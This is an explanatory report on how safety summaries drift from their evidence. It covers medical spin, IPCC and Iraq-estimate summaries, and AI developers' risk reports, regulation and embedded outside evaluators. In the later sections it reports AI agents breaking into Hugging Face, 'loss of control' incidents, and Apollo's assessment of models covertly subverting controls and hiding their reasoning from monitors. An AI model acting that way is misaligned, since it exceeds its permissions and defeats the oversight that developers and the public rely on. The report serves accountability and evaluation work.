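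*'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review of 35 reports, found only two that examined whether spin changes what readers believe. In one, 300 clinicians who worked on trials each read a cancer abstract, either the original with spin or a rewritten version without it. Those who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a ten-point scale, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.35 points. Surprisingly, they also rated the trial as less rigorous.

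Patients are easier to mislead than clinicians. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, gave 900 people, mostly patients, a news story about a drug study, with or without spin. On a ten-point scale, readers of the spun version rated the drug's likelihood of helping 1.7 points higher for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 higher for early human trials and 2.3 higher for late randomised trials. These effects are two to three times as large as the effect on clinicians. Part of the gap may be due to the rewriting, since the researchers added warnings to the clean versions as well as removing the spin. A company director reading a safety summary can probably resist spin better than a patient but less well than a clinician.

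One experiment suggests that properly reporting the main result alongside the conclusion helps readers judge whether the conclusion is overstated. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed a trial in which 567 Japanese primary care doctors judged how valid an abstract's conclusion was. Some conclusions were overstated, but the researchers had made sure that every abstract properly reported its primary outcome. On average, the doctors judged soundly whether or not the conclusion was overstated. They could compare it with the result a few lines above, and most took less than four minutes.

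Including the result in an abstract does not reliably protect readers from an overstated conclusion. Of the 286 doctors who read one, 127 still gave it five or more out of ten for validity. Every abstract in the trial included the result, so the researchers did not measure how much including it helped. Doctors who had led research projects were better at marking down overstated conclusions, but they also marked down sound ones more often, so they were probably more suspicious in general rather than more skilled.

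A doctor's odds of spotting an overstatement fell by about a third for each extra ten years since graduation. The paper, which is about inaccurate summaries, opens its discussion section with a summary that reverses this finding, in which the longer-serving doctors have better judgement, and the mistake remained after peer review.

Telling readers about an author's interests seems to help less than one might hope. In a randomised trial with general practitioners, reported in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues found no evidence that adding such information to an abstract had a large effect on the doctors' confidence in its conclusions. ONR's requirement that nuclear companies declare their use of AI similarly relies on readers being more critical once warned.

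### Telling authors and checking their work

In *Can the accuracy of abstracts be improved by providing specific instructions?*, Pitkin and Branagan (1998) tested whether telling authors about common defects made their abstracts more accurate. When the editors of a medical journal returned manuscripts for revision, a randomly chosen group of authors also received a description of three such defects: figures that disagreed with the article, information that was not in the article, and conclusions that the abstract did not justify.

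The instructions made no detectable difference. Of the revised abstracts, 25 of 89 (28%) were defective in the group that received instructions and 30 of 114 (26%) in the group that did not. The trial was too small to rule out an effect. By a rough calculation from these figures, the instructions could have reduced the defect rate by about ten percentage points or increased it by somewhat more. But they clearly did not solve the problem, even for authors who knew what to look for and had the manuscript in front of them.

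Pitkin and colleagues concluded that journals had to verify each item in the abstract themselves, line by line or even word by word. JAMA had already begun in January 1998, when its editors started checking every abstract against eleven criteria, as Winker (1999) describes in *The Need for Concrete Improvement in Abstract Quality*. The criteria required that figures match the article, results be given as numbers, differences be stated in absolute as well as relative terms, and conclusions fit the findings.

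In November 1997, before the checks began, more than half of 21 research articles had some discrepancy between abstract and text, compared with none of 27 a year later. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the figures were unpublished, there was no comparison journal, and JAMA was assessing its own programme. By the rule of three applied earlier to the 300 clean tests, finding no discrepancies in 27 articles is still compatible with a true discrepancy rate of up to about 11%.

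Better evidence that enforcement matters comes from a study of a 2008 guideline on what abstracts of randomised trials should contain. Of five leading journals, two enforced the guideline, one only mentioned it in its instructions to authors, and two did neither. The study compared abstracts from before and after the guideline, allowing for the existing trend. In the journals that enforced it, abstracts immediately began to include about 1.5 more of the recommended items on average, while the other journals showed no such jump. The study measured completeness, not accuracy, and the journals were not chosen at random. Still, it compares mentioning a rule with enforcing it, which is very close to comparing instructions with checks.

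*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial in which manuscripts improved more when a statistician joined the usual reviewers. Suggesting that the reviewers use a checklist had no clear effect. In a second randomised trial, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), an expert checked half of 24 manuscripts for completeness, and those manuscripts ended up more complete than the others. Both trials assessed whole articles, so they are only indirect evidence about abstracts.

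But checking can fail too. In non-randomised studies of medical treatments, peer reviewers missed the spin in 76% of the abstract conclusions that contained it. Reviewers sometimes asked for more spin, and authors usually added it. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce 'spin' in biomedical literature* summarises a 2021 randomised trial in which an editorial intervention aimed at abstract conclusions had no significant effect. Spin is harder to correct than a wrong number because the author can always argue about whether a word such as "promising" goes too far.

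The whole editorial process seems to improve abstracts. Kotanidis and colleagues followed 496 reports of randomised trials submitted to the New England Journal of Medicine in 2022. The journal rejected most of them, and other journals later published those. According to HealthDay (2025), 59% of the abstracts improved between submission and publication, and the conclusion changed more often than any other part. At the five most-cited general journals, 72% improved, compared with 48% elsewhere. Those more selective journals may have attracted authors who were more willing to revise, so the gap does not show how much their editing achieved.

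Checking therefore probably works where instruction does not, if the checker has a specific list of things to verify and the journal will not publish until the author fixes any problems found. Ordinary peer review, which amounts to asking experts for a general opinion, misses most of the spin.

### The climate panel's summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, condenses reports of around a thousand pages or more into a Summary for Policymakers of a few dozen pages at most. Scientists draft the summary, and government delegates approve it line by line at a meeting where the scientists can object to any wording that departs from the chapters. Each main statement ends with a short trace link, the numbers of the chapter sections that support it.

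The authors also use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Changing "likely" to "very likely" therefore changes the claim, and a reviewer can catch this by comparing the summary with the chapter.

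The section numbers did not prevent errors in the 2007 report. In early 2010, critics pointed out that one chapter contained a prediction, with no sound basis, that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. Another chapter gave the share of the Netherlands below sea level as 55%, when the true figure was 26% and a further 29% was at risk of river flooding. The Dutch government asked the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency to audit the report's regional findings. The agency was not entirely independent, because it had supplied the wrong Dutch figure itself.

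In *Assessing an IPCC Assessment* (2010), the agency traced around thirty summary statements about regional impacts back through the chapters to the original research. It found no errors that undermined the main conclusions, but the basis for some statements was hard to trace, often because the authors had relied on expert judgement without explaining it. It also found a new error in the chapter on Africa, whose authors had misread a projected 50 to 60% fall in strong winds and turbulence at sea as a fall of the same size in the productivity of anchovy fisheries. Checking a summary against that chapter would not have revealed the mistake, because the chapter itself was wrong.

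The auditors also found that the IPCC's summaries concentrated on the most harmful effects of climate change and left others out, and that readers could not easily tell. Warning governments about the worst risks is a legitimate aim, but a reader who mistakes this selection for a balanced account will be misled even if every statement is correct.

The InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures later in 2010. It criticised authors for expressing high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence. The IPCC responded with new guidance that asked authors for a "traceable account" of how they reached each judgement of confidence, and in 2011 it adopted a formal procedure for correcting errors. Someone would have to repeat the Dutch audit on a later report to know whether the summaries became more accurate.

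Readers may also misunderstand the IPCC's fixed probability terms. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested the terms on members of the public in 24 countries. People tended to read them as closer to even odds than the IPCC intended, so "very likely" sounded less certain than 90%. They did better when the numerical range appeared beside the words in the sentence, which suggests that a glossary at the back is a poor substitute.

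Governments that approve a summary provide a check on it, but they also have an interest in what it says. In 2014, government delegates removed material that grouped countries by income from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary on cutting emissions, because some governments feared it would weaken their position in climate negotiations. The scientists could block false additions but could not stop delegates from removing accurate material. The removed material stayed in the full report.

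### The Iraq weapons estimate

In October 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on a war, American intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes in about three weeks. The estimate opened with a few pages of "key judgments", one of which was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the estimate with the intelligence reports behind it. Its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the major key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. For example, the estimate claimed that Iraq had biological weapons, but the reports showed only that it had equipment and materials it could have used to make them. The agencies had also failed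 to explain to policymakers how uncertain the judgments were.

Part of the problem was "layering", the committee's term for building new assessments on earlier ones without carrying the earlier doubts forward. Analysts could then treat a guess as a premise. This is worse than the example of ten claims at 95% each, because the analysts had stopped accounting for the doubts at all.

The same month, the agencies published a further, unclassified summary for the public, from which they had removed phrases such as "we judge" and some of the dissenting views. The committee considered this a misrepresentation to the public. A senator with the right clearance could find the dissents in the classified estimate, but members of the public had no way to know that the agencies disagreed among themselves.

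Later standards addressed these faults fairly directly. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2007) requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. Its 2015 revision ties words for likelihood to probabilities. Directive 206 (2007) requires source references in finished reports, so a reader with access can trace a judgement to the reporting behind it.

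In Directive 203, "likely" means a 55 to 80% chance, whereas for the IPCC it means at least 66%. An intelligence analyst would therefore call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale would not. A fixed vocabulary prevents this confusion only if readers know which one the author is using.

There is little public evidence on whether the standards work. Officials review samples of reports against them, but the public cannot repeat those reviews because the reports and their sources are usually secret. The standards could not have made the 2002 sources reliable, but they might have made it harder to write "has" when the evidence supported only "could have".

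### Summaries written by language models

Authors increasingly use language models to condense documents, and the models also tend to overstate. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. A typical case is a change from the past tense to the present, such as from "the drug reduced pain in these patients" to "the drug reduces pain".

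The worst models, which included ChatGPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. Where human experts' summaries were available for comparison, the models' were nearly five times as likely to contain a broad generalisation. Asking a model to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, and instructing authors had also not been enough in the 1998 trial.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are out of date. In the study, newer models tended to generalise more than older ones, but two years of development could have reversed that. Anyone who uses a current model to summarise a safety case would need to test it on similar documents, because its reputation for general ability does not show whether it has this fault.

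Language models can also check summaries. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* compares GPT models and prompts for detecting spin in cancer trials. It notes that researchers find it hard to tell spin from a fair, comprehensive presentation, which is one reason their counts of spin differ. A model cannot reliably identify spin when the experts who grade it disagree about what counts as spin.

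Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, built a system that splits a model's medical answer into separate statements and checks whether the source cited for each one supports it. Its verdicts matched the consensus of a group of doctors 88% of the time. It found that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the cited source.

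At 88% agreement, a panel of doctors would dispute about 48 of the verdicts on a summary with 400 references. That is accurate enough to decide where a reviewer should look first, but not to certify the summary. Such a system also traces only from the summary to the evidence, so it would miss any finding that the author left out.

### Which checks have the best evidence

Instructions to authors do little by themselves. Of the results here, this one has perhaps the firmest support, because a randomised trial tested such instructions directly and measured the relevant outcome. A company policy that tells staff to write balanced summaries is much the same remedy.

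Among the checks that seem to work, adding a reviewer with a specific task has the best evidence. Two randomised trials support it, though both were small and measured the quality of whole articles. Enforcement by editors has the next best evidence. The comparison of five journals is fairly convincing evidence that it improves completeness, and JAMA's before-and-after count is the only one of these results that directly concerns accuracy. It shows the largest effect of any check here, but its design is among the weakest.

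Printing the main result beside the conclusion ranks lower because the case for it depends on comparing two experiments with different readers, questions and abstracts. But it takes almost no effort and would have helped with the Columbia slide, which had a reassuring title and gave the size of the foam in the last line.

The evidence on section references and fixed uncertainty terms consists of one audit and some research on how readers understand the terms. Both practices make errors easier to find, but no study shows that they reduce the number of errors authors make. The intelligence standards rank last because secrecy leaves little public evidence about their results, so the low rank does not mean that they fail.

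Most of this evidence concerns authors with something to gain. Researchers want a publication and often a successful treatment, and they spin their results even when nobody pays them to. The systematic review of spin found no conclusive link with industry funding, so an engineer or AI researcher with no shares in the company could overstate their findings in the same way.

The medical checks, however, depend on an editor who can read the whole article and refuse to publish it until the abstract matches. A company that publishes its own safety summary has nobody with both powers. A reviewer it hires may be able to read the evidence but have no power to delay the release, and an outside critic can object but usually cannot see the evidence. JAMA's result is therefore unlikely to carry over to either kind of review.

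An editor compares an abstract only with the article, which the same authors wrote. A company that expects a line-by-line check could make its summary match its technical report by leaving unfavorable results out of both. To find those omissions, a reviewer would have to start with the raw test records and trace the results up to the report and summary.

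## What AI developers publish and who can see the evidence behind it

The raw test records for an AI model stay on its developer's computers. The public reads a system card or a risk report, some regulators receive a longer document, and since October 2026 a few outside researchers have worked inside the companies. These readers can trace a published claim to its evidence only as far as the developer, or occasionally the law, lets them.

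### The documents and what lies beneath them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a system card, which Google calls a model card, when they release a major model. The material behind each card may consist only of test results, logs and the internal discussion about whether to release the model.

A test result also means little without a description of how the developer ran the test. OpenAI notes that a model's performance depends on the "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and helps it recover from mistakes. In its view, the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the test setup was designed for. If a system card did this for every result, readers could at least see which claim each test is meant to support.

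In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a more ambitious document, the risk report. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits it to publishing one every three to six months. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, requires each report to cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. In each report, Anthropic must describe the threats, evidence and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

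Anthropic also has to disclose where it departed from the safeguards in its previous report and which of its published safety goals it missed. A risk report is the closest AI equivalent of the defence safety case report because both record progress as well as the safety argument.

The private version of each risk report is essentially the public one with fewer redactions, and Anthropic's policy does not require a separate, fuller safety case. The policy recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety, for example that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic declines to commit to these recommendations unless its competitors do the same. So the risk report may be the only connected argument that anyone has written, with no other document between it and the evidence.

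Risk reports also go out of date. Each describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so readers may be relying on seven-month-old information by the time the next one appears. Anthropic promises a separate analysis between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model, but the company itself decides what counts as significant.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has full safety cases behind the documents it publishes. It publishes system cards and safety overviews, and in September 2026 it wrote about safety cases for training models. In November it described its outside assessments as complementing "our safety cases", in a post that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI therefore appears to have some fuller internal arguments. But it had called safety cases an aspiration only two months earlier, so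 there may not be a finished one behind every system card or overview.

Google DeepMind publishes reports under its Frontier Safety Framework alongside the model cards for its strongest models. The September 2025 version of the framework provides for an internal safety case review before launch if a model reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which it could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Some of Google's reports should therefore be backed by a fuller internal safety case. For a model below that level, the published report and the test results may be all there is.

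### Why developers redact

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive. Malicious actors could use a detailed account of a safeguard to get around it, and they could learn from a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon even if the safeguard works perfectly. The company's policy also allows redactions to protect personal privacy and comply with the law.

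Trade secrets are the most difficult category. Withholding a training method mainly protects the company, unlike withholding a recipe for a pathogen, which protects everybody. A reviewer may also need to know the training method. For example, if a developer rewarded a model for pleasing its testers, that would affect how far anyone should trust its good behaviour in tests. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that disputes have arisen because the same information can be both intellectual property and relevant to risk.

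Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public risk report and aims to justify each one briefly. This improves on the public summary of the 2002 Iraq estimate, which had no such markings. But a marked redaction shows only that the private report contained something more. If the authors also left a failed test out of the private report, the public report would have no redaction to indicate the omission.

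### What the law requires

Developers can use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. Before a signatory puts one of the most capable models on the market, it must send a full model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, which makes it close to a safety case. It must also include random samples of inputs and outputs from the tests, which are much harder to cherry-pick than examples the developer chooses. Few other rules in this field give regulators any raw evidence.

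The public gets only a summary of the full report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developer may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The Code does not require the summary to cite sections of the full report. Only readers with both documents, such as officials, could check a statement in the summary against the full report.

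California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, along with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. It must also regularly report to the state's emergency office on its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, where some of the most serious risks may arise, but the office receives only summaries of these assessments.

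SB 53 does not require developers to link a summary to its evidence, but two of its provisions help indirectly. A developer that redacts a published document must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

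The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This is fair to honest authors, but a developer who sincerely explains away a bad test result may well be within the law. Dropping a qualifier from a sentence could violate the ban, but enforcing it would require someone to discover that the qualifier had existed.

A lawsuit is one way to check a safety summary against the evidence behind it, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. The case may eventually reveal whether OpenAI's internal records matched its public statements, but litigation is slow and usually begins after something has gone wrong.

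New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for an outsider to repeat them. The governor negotiated changes before signing it that brought it close to California's SB 53, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. Like SB 53, the Act relies on published documents and does not require developers to show which test supports which statement.

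Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An audit could make published claims traceable to the evidence if the auditor checked them against the test records. It would achieve much less if the auditor only confirmed that the company had followed its own procedures. Anthropic already plans to commission a third-party review roughly once a year, but its policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which in defence terms covers the safety auditor's job but not the safety assessor's.

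Developers now have documents that explain how they comply with AI laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU, but said that a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight. Someone who reads this framework alone will therefore see only part of OpenAI's safety process.

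### Public, regulator and confidential reviewer

Members of the public can check whether a risk report is consistent with itself and with other published documents. They can also check whether its conclusions are stronger than the reported results support, but they usually cannot examine the evidence behind those results.

A regulator with the full report can also check whether anything important is missing from the public summary, but has to ask for the underlying records to find a test that is missing from both.

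Independent reviewers with confidential access might be able to do both jobs, depending on the terms. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, external reviewers receive the risk report with only legally required redactions, and they publish their view of its reasoning, its conclusions and the public version's redactions. They can publish criticism of Anthropic as long as they do not disclose confidential information.

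The reviewers still receive a report, however, and although Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions, it does not promise them the test records. The reviewers can therefore judge whether the public version fairly reflects the private one and whether the evidence in the private version supports its argument, but the policy gives them no right to find out whether that version contains all the evidence.

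The review is also compulsory only when the report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research by Anthropic's definition and is so heavily redacted that an outside reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic's executives or governing bodies decide whether both conditions apply, but at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, has also been able to request a review regardless of that decision.

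Another weakness is the timing of the external review. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. The external reviewers get it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Their criticism may improve the next report but can easily arrive too late to affect the decision this one supported. In future, Anthropic would like to complete the external review before the board's review.

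Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year. Still, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is right that risk reports make the company more transparent but rely largely on what it chooses to report about itself.

### METR inside Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and that such tests could not have caught behaviour that arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone cannot assess these procedures.

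In September, Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment by evaluators who work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Under Anthropic's programme, which had started by 15 October, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material.

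Two Reuters reports carried by CNA differ on what METR's team can see at Anthropic. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to the team. The shorter version, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of the architecture as grounds for redacting what METR publishes. The difference matters because METR can judge whether a missing architectural detail would change a reader's mind only if it can see the architecture.

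Most of Anthropic's evaluators will have fewer rights than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Because "independent evaluator" can mean either a team that can publish over the company's objections or one that needs its permission, a risk report that mentions outside review should specify which kind of evaluator was involved.

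These terms came out of negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took longer and agreed to less. On 22 September it published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles include time for the company to fix problems before the findings are published. That is sensible for a security hole, since early publication would help attackers. But a report published after the fix needs to include the date of the original problem, or readers will not learn that the model was already in use when the safeguard failed.

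OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations. The terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
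| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with its training, test and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

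Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. OpenAI presented the programme as beginning in November, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo gave no start date. Goodfire's work differs because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work.

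Apollo's assignment comes closest to the review of a safety case, because it will assess four explicit claims:

- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their controls;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. If a model could hide its reasoning, a search that found no attempts would be weak evidence that none occurred. Readers cannot judge how strong the evidence from a clean record of internal use is until Apollo reports how confident it is in detection.

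OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but not merely because it is unfavourable. It can also ask for parts of Apollo's two reports to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects the conclusion and the reader's ability to assess it. In the worst case, the reader sees the conclusion and a description of what is missing, but can't trace the conclusion to its evidence and has to rely on Apollo's reputation.

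Under a stricter rule for conversations with staff, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule has some merit, since a casual remark is weak evidence and an employee can be wrong. But outsiders also rely on employees to learn that a record exists. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers at least know that something is missing.

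Many researchers think these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

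Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but some of the article's evidence comes from OpenAI's own announcement, where OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz seems about right that the pilots are valuable and the partners credible, but that this is not employee-level access. The assessors can speak only to approved staff, a restriction that would make it hard for an employee to do their job.

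Even with more access, outside reviewers may have too much evidence to analyze themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### The power to demand documents

A British nuclear operator cannot decide which of its safety documents the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) may see. Its site licence lets ONR require copies of them, and inspectors have legal powers to demand records. ONR can also withhold permission for an activity until the evidence satisfies it. In defence, the Ministry of Defence is the customer, so it can write access to the evidence into the contract and refuse to accept a system if the contractor withholds that evidence.

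The AI Office has the nearest equivalent. Signatories to the Code keep further documents for the office, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its powers under the AI Act to demand information, test a model and, if necessary, restrict its sale. But developers do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, and California does not require approval either.

METR may see more of Anthropic's daily work than a regulator who receives a finished report, including failed tests and internal arguments that never make it into one. But Anthropic chose METR, agreed the terms and decides whether to act on the findings, whereas ONR's inspectors do not need a company's invitation.

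Legal power is of little use if officials do not exercise it, as the Nimrod case showed. None of these arrangements gives the regulator a list of every document in the case, like the one the UK HPR1000 applicant gave ONR. For most AI models, an official who wanted to read the evidence would therefore first have to find out what records exist.

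## How closely AI safety summaries match their evidence

Outsiders have checked some AI safety summaries, usually from public documents but in a few cases with confidential material. They seldom found false statements. More often, the developer reported test results and a conclusion but left out the reasoning that should connect them.

### From o3's test results to its safety rating

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman took a safety conclusion, collected the published results behind it and asked why the conclusion followed from them. Newer models have replaced all the ones he discussed, but his method works on any system card.

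One of his examples was o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal advisory group decided that o3 did not reach this threshold. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports four biological tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Long questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat | A version trained not to refuse scored above 20% at every stage, and OpenAI noted that the test was nearing its useful limit |
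| 350 questions on fixing virology experiments | Above the human average of 40%, but so was the older GPT-4o |
| 108 questions on correcting laboratory protocols | Below the experts' consensus score of 54%, and in all but one version below their median of 42% |
| Questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Below the experts' consensus score of 80%, but above the 63% that marks the 80th percentile of PhD experts |

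OpenAI concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat and that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices. It did not say what score would have led it to rate o3 as High or how it weighed the four results. Stein-Perlman thought the results certainly did not rule out dangerous capability and, if anything, suggested it.

His own summary overstated the evidence. He wrote that the models matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on the last three tests. This is true of the virology test and partly true of the tacit knowledge test, but on the laboratory protocols test nearly every version did worse than the median expert.

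The slip matters because the protocol result is probably the best evidence for OpenAI's rating. A model that corrects laboratory work less well than a PhD scientist may be of limited use to someone with no training. OpenAI did not make this argument, and the argument is incomplete, because a novice knows so much less than the scientists that a model could perform worse than them and still help the novice a great deal.

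The virology test is even less informative. GPT-4o also beat the human average, and OpenAI evidently didn't consider it dangerous. The threshold for danger must have been something other than the human average, and readers had to guess what it was.

### The other two developers, and the replies

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently or completely help people through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. The company published the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

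Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was less capable than Opus, which does not show that Sonnet was safe. For an earlier model, Anthropic had called one of its biology tests saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the test to rule out danger any longer. The Claude 4 system card reported that the models were below that test's threshold but did not repeat the warning.

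Stein-Perlman also complained about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. In an extreme case, the score on one set of Meta's cyber tests rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation. When Google DeepMind allowed its model several attempts at a test of AI research, the score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72. Stein-Perlman admitted that he had cherry-picked such examples, because too little was public for a systematic study.

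Stein-Perlman's post drew 13 comments on the forum LessWrong, none identifiably from the companies. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that tests leave out long-term memory and learning on the job, so a model can score well and still be of little practical use. But this commenter could not see why Anthropic had judged Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. Stein-Perlman doubted that the tests mattered much because he did not expect them to change companies' decisions.

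In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025), of the research institute Epoch AI, examined the biological tests of eight developers. They argued that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because written questions don't test manual skill or access to a laboratory.

This weakens Stein-Perlman's suggestion that o3's results pointed to danger, but it does not supply the explanation missing from OpenAI. Ho and Berg also thought that Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions for Opus 4. Anthropic had claimed only that it could not clearly rule out the risk, and ambiguous results are enough to support that claim.

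### Scoring system cards against STREAM

Stein-Perlman chose which missing details to criticize. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a fixed standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria include reporting the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the uncertainty in the score and how well humans did.

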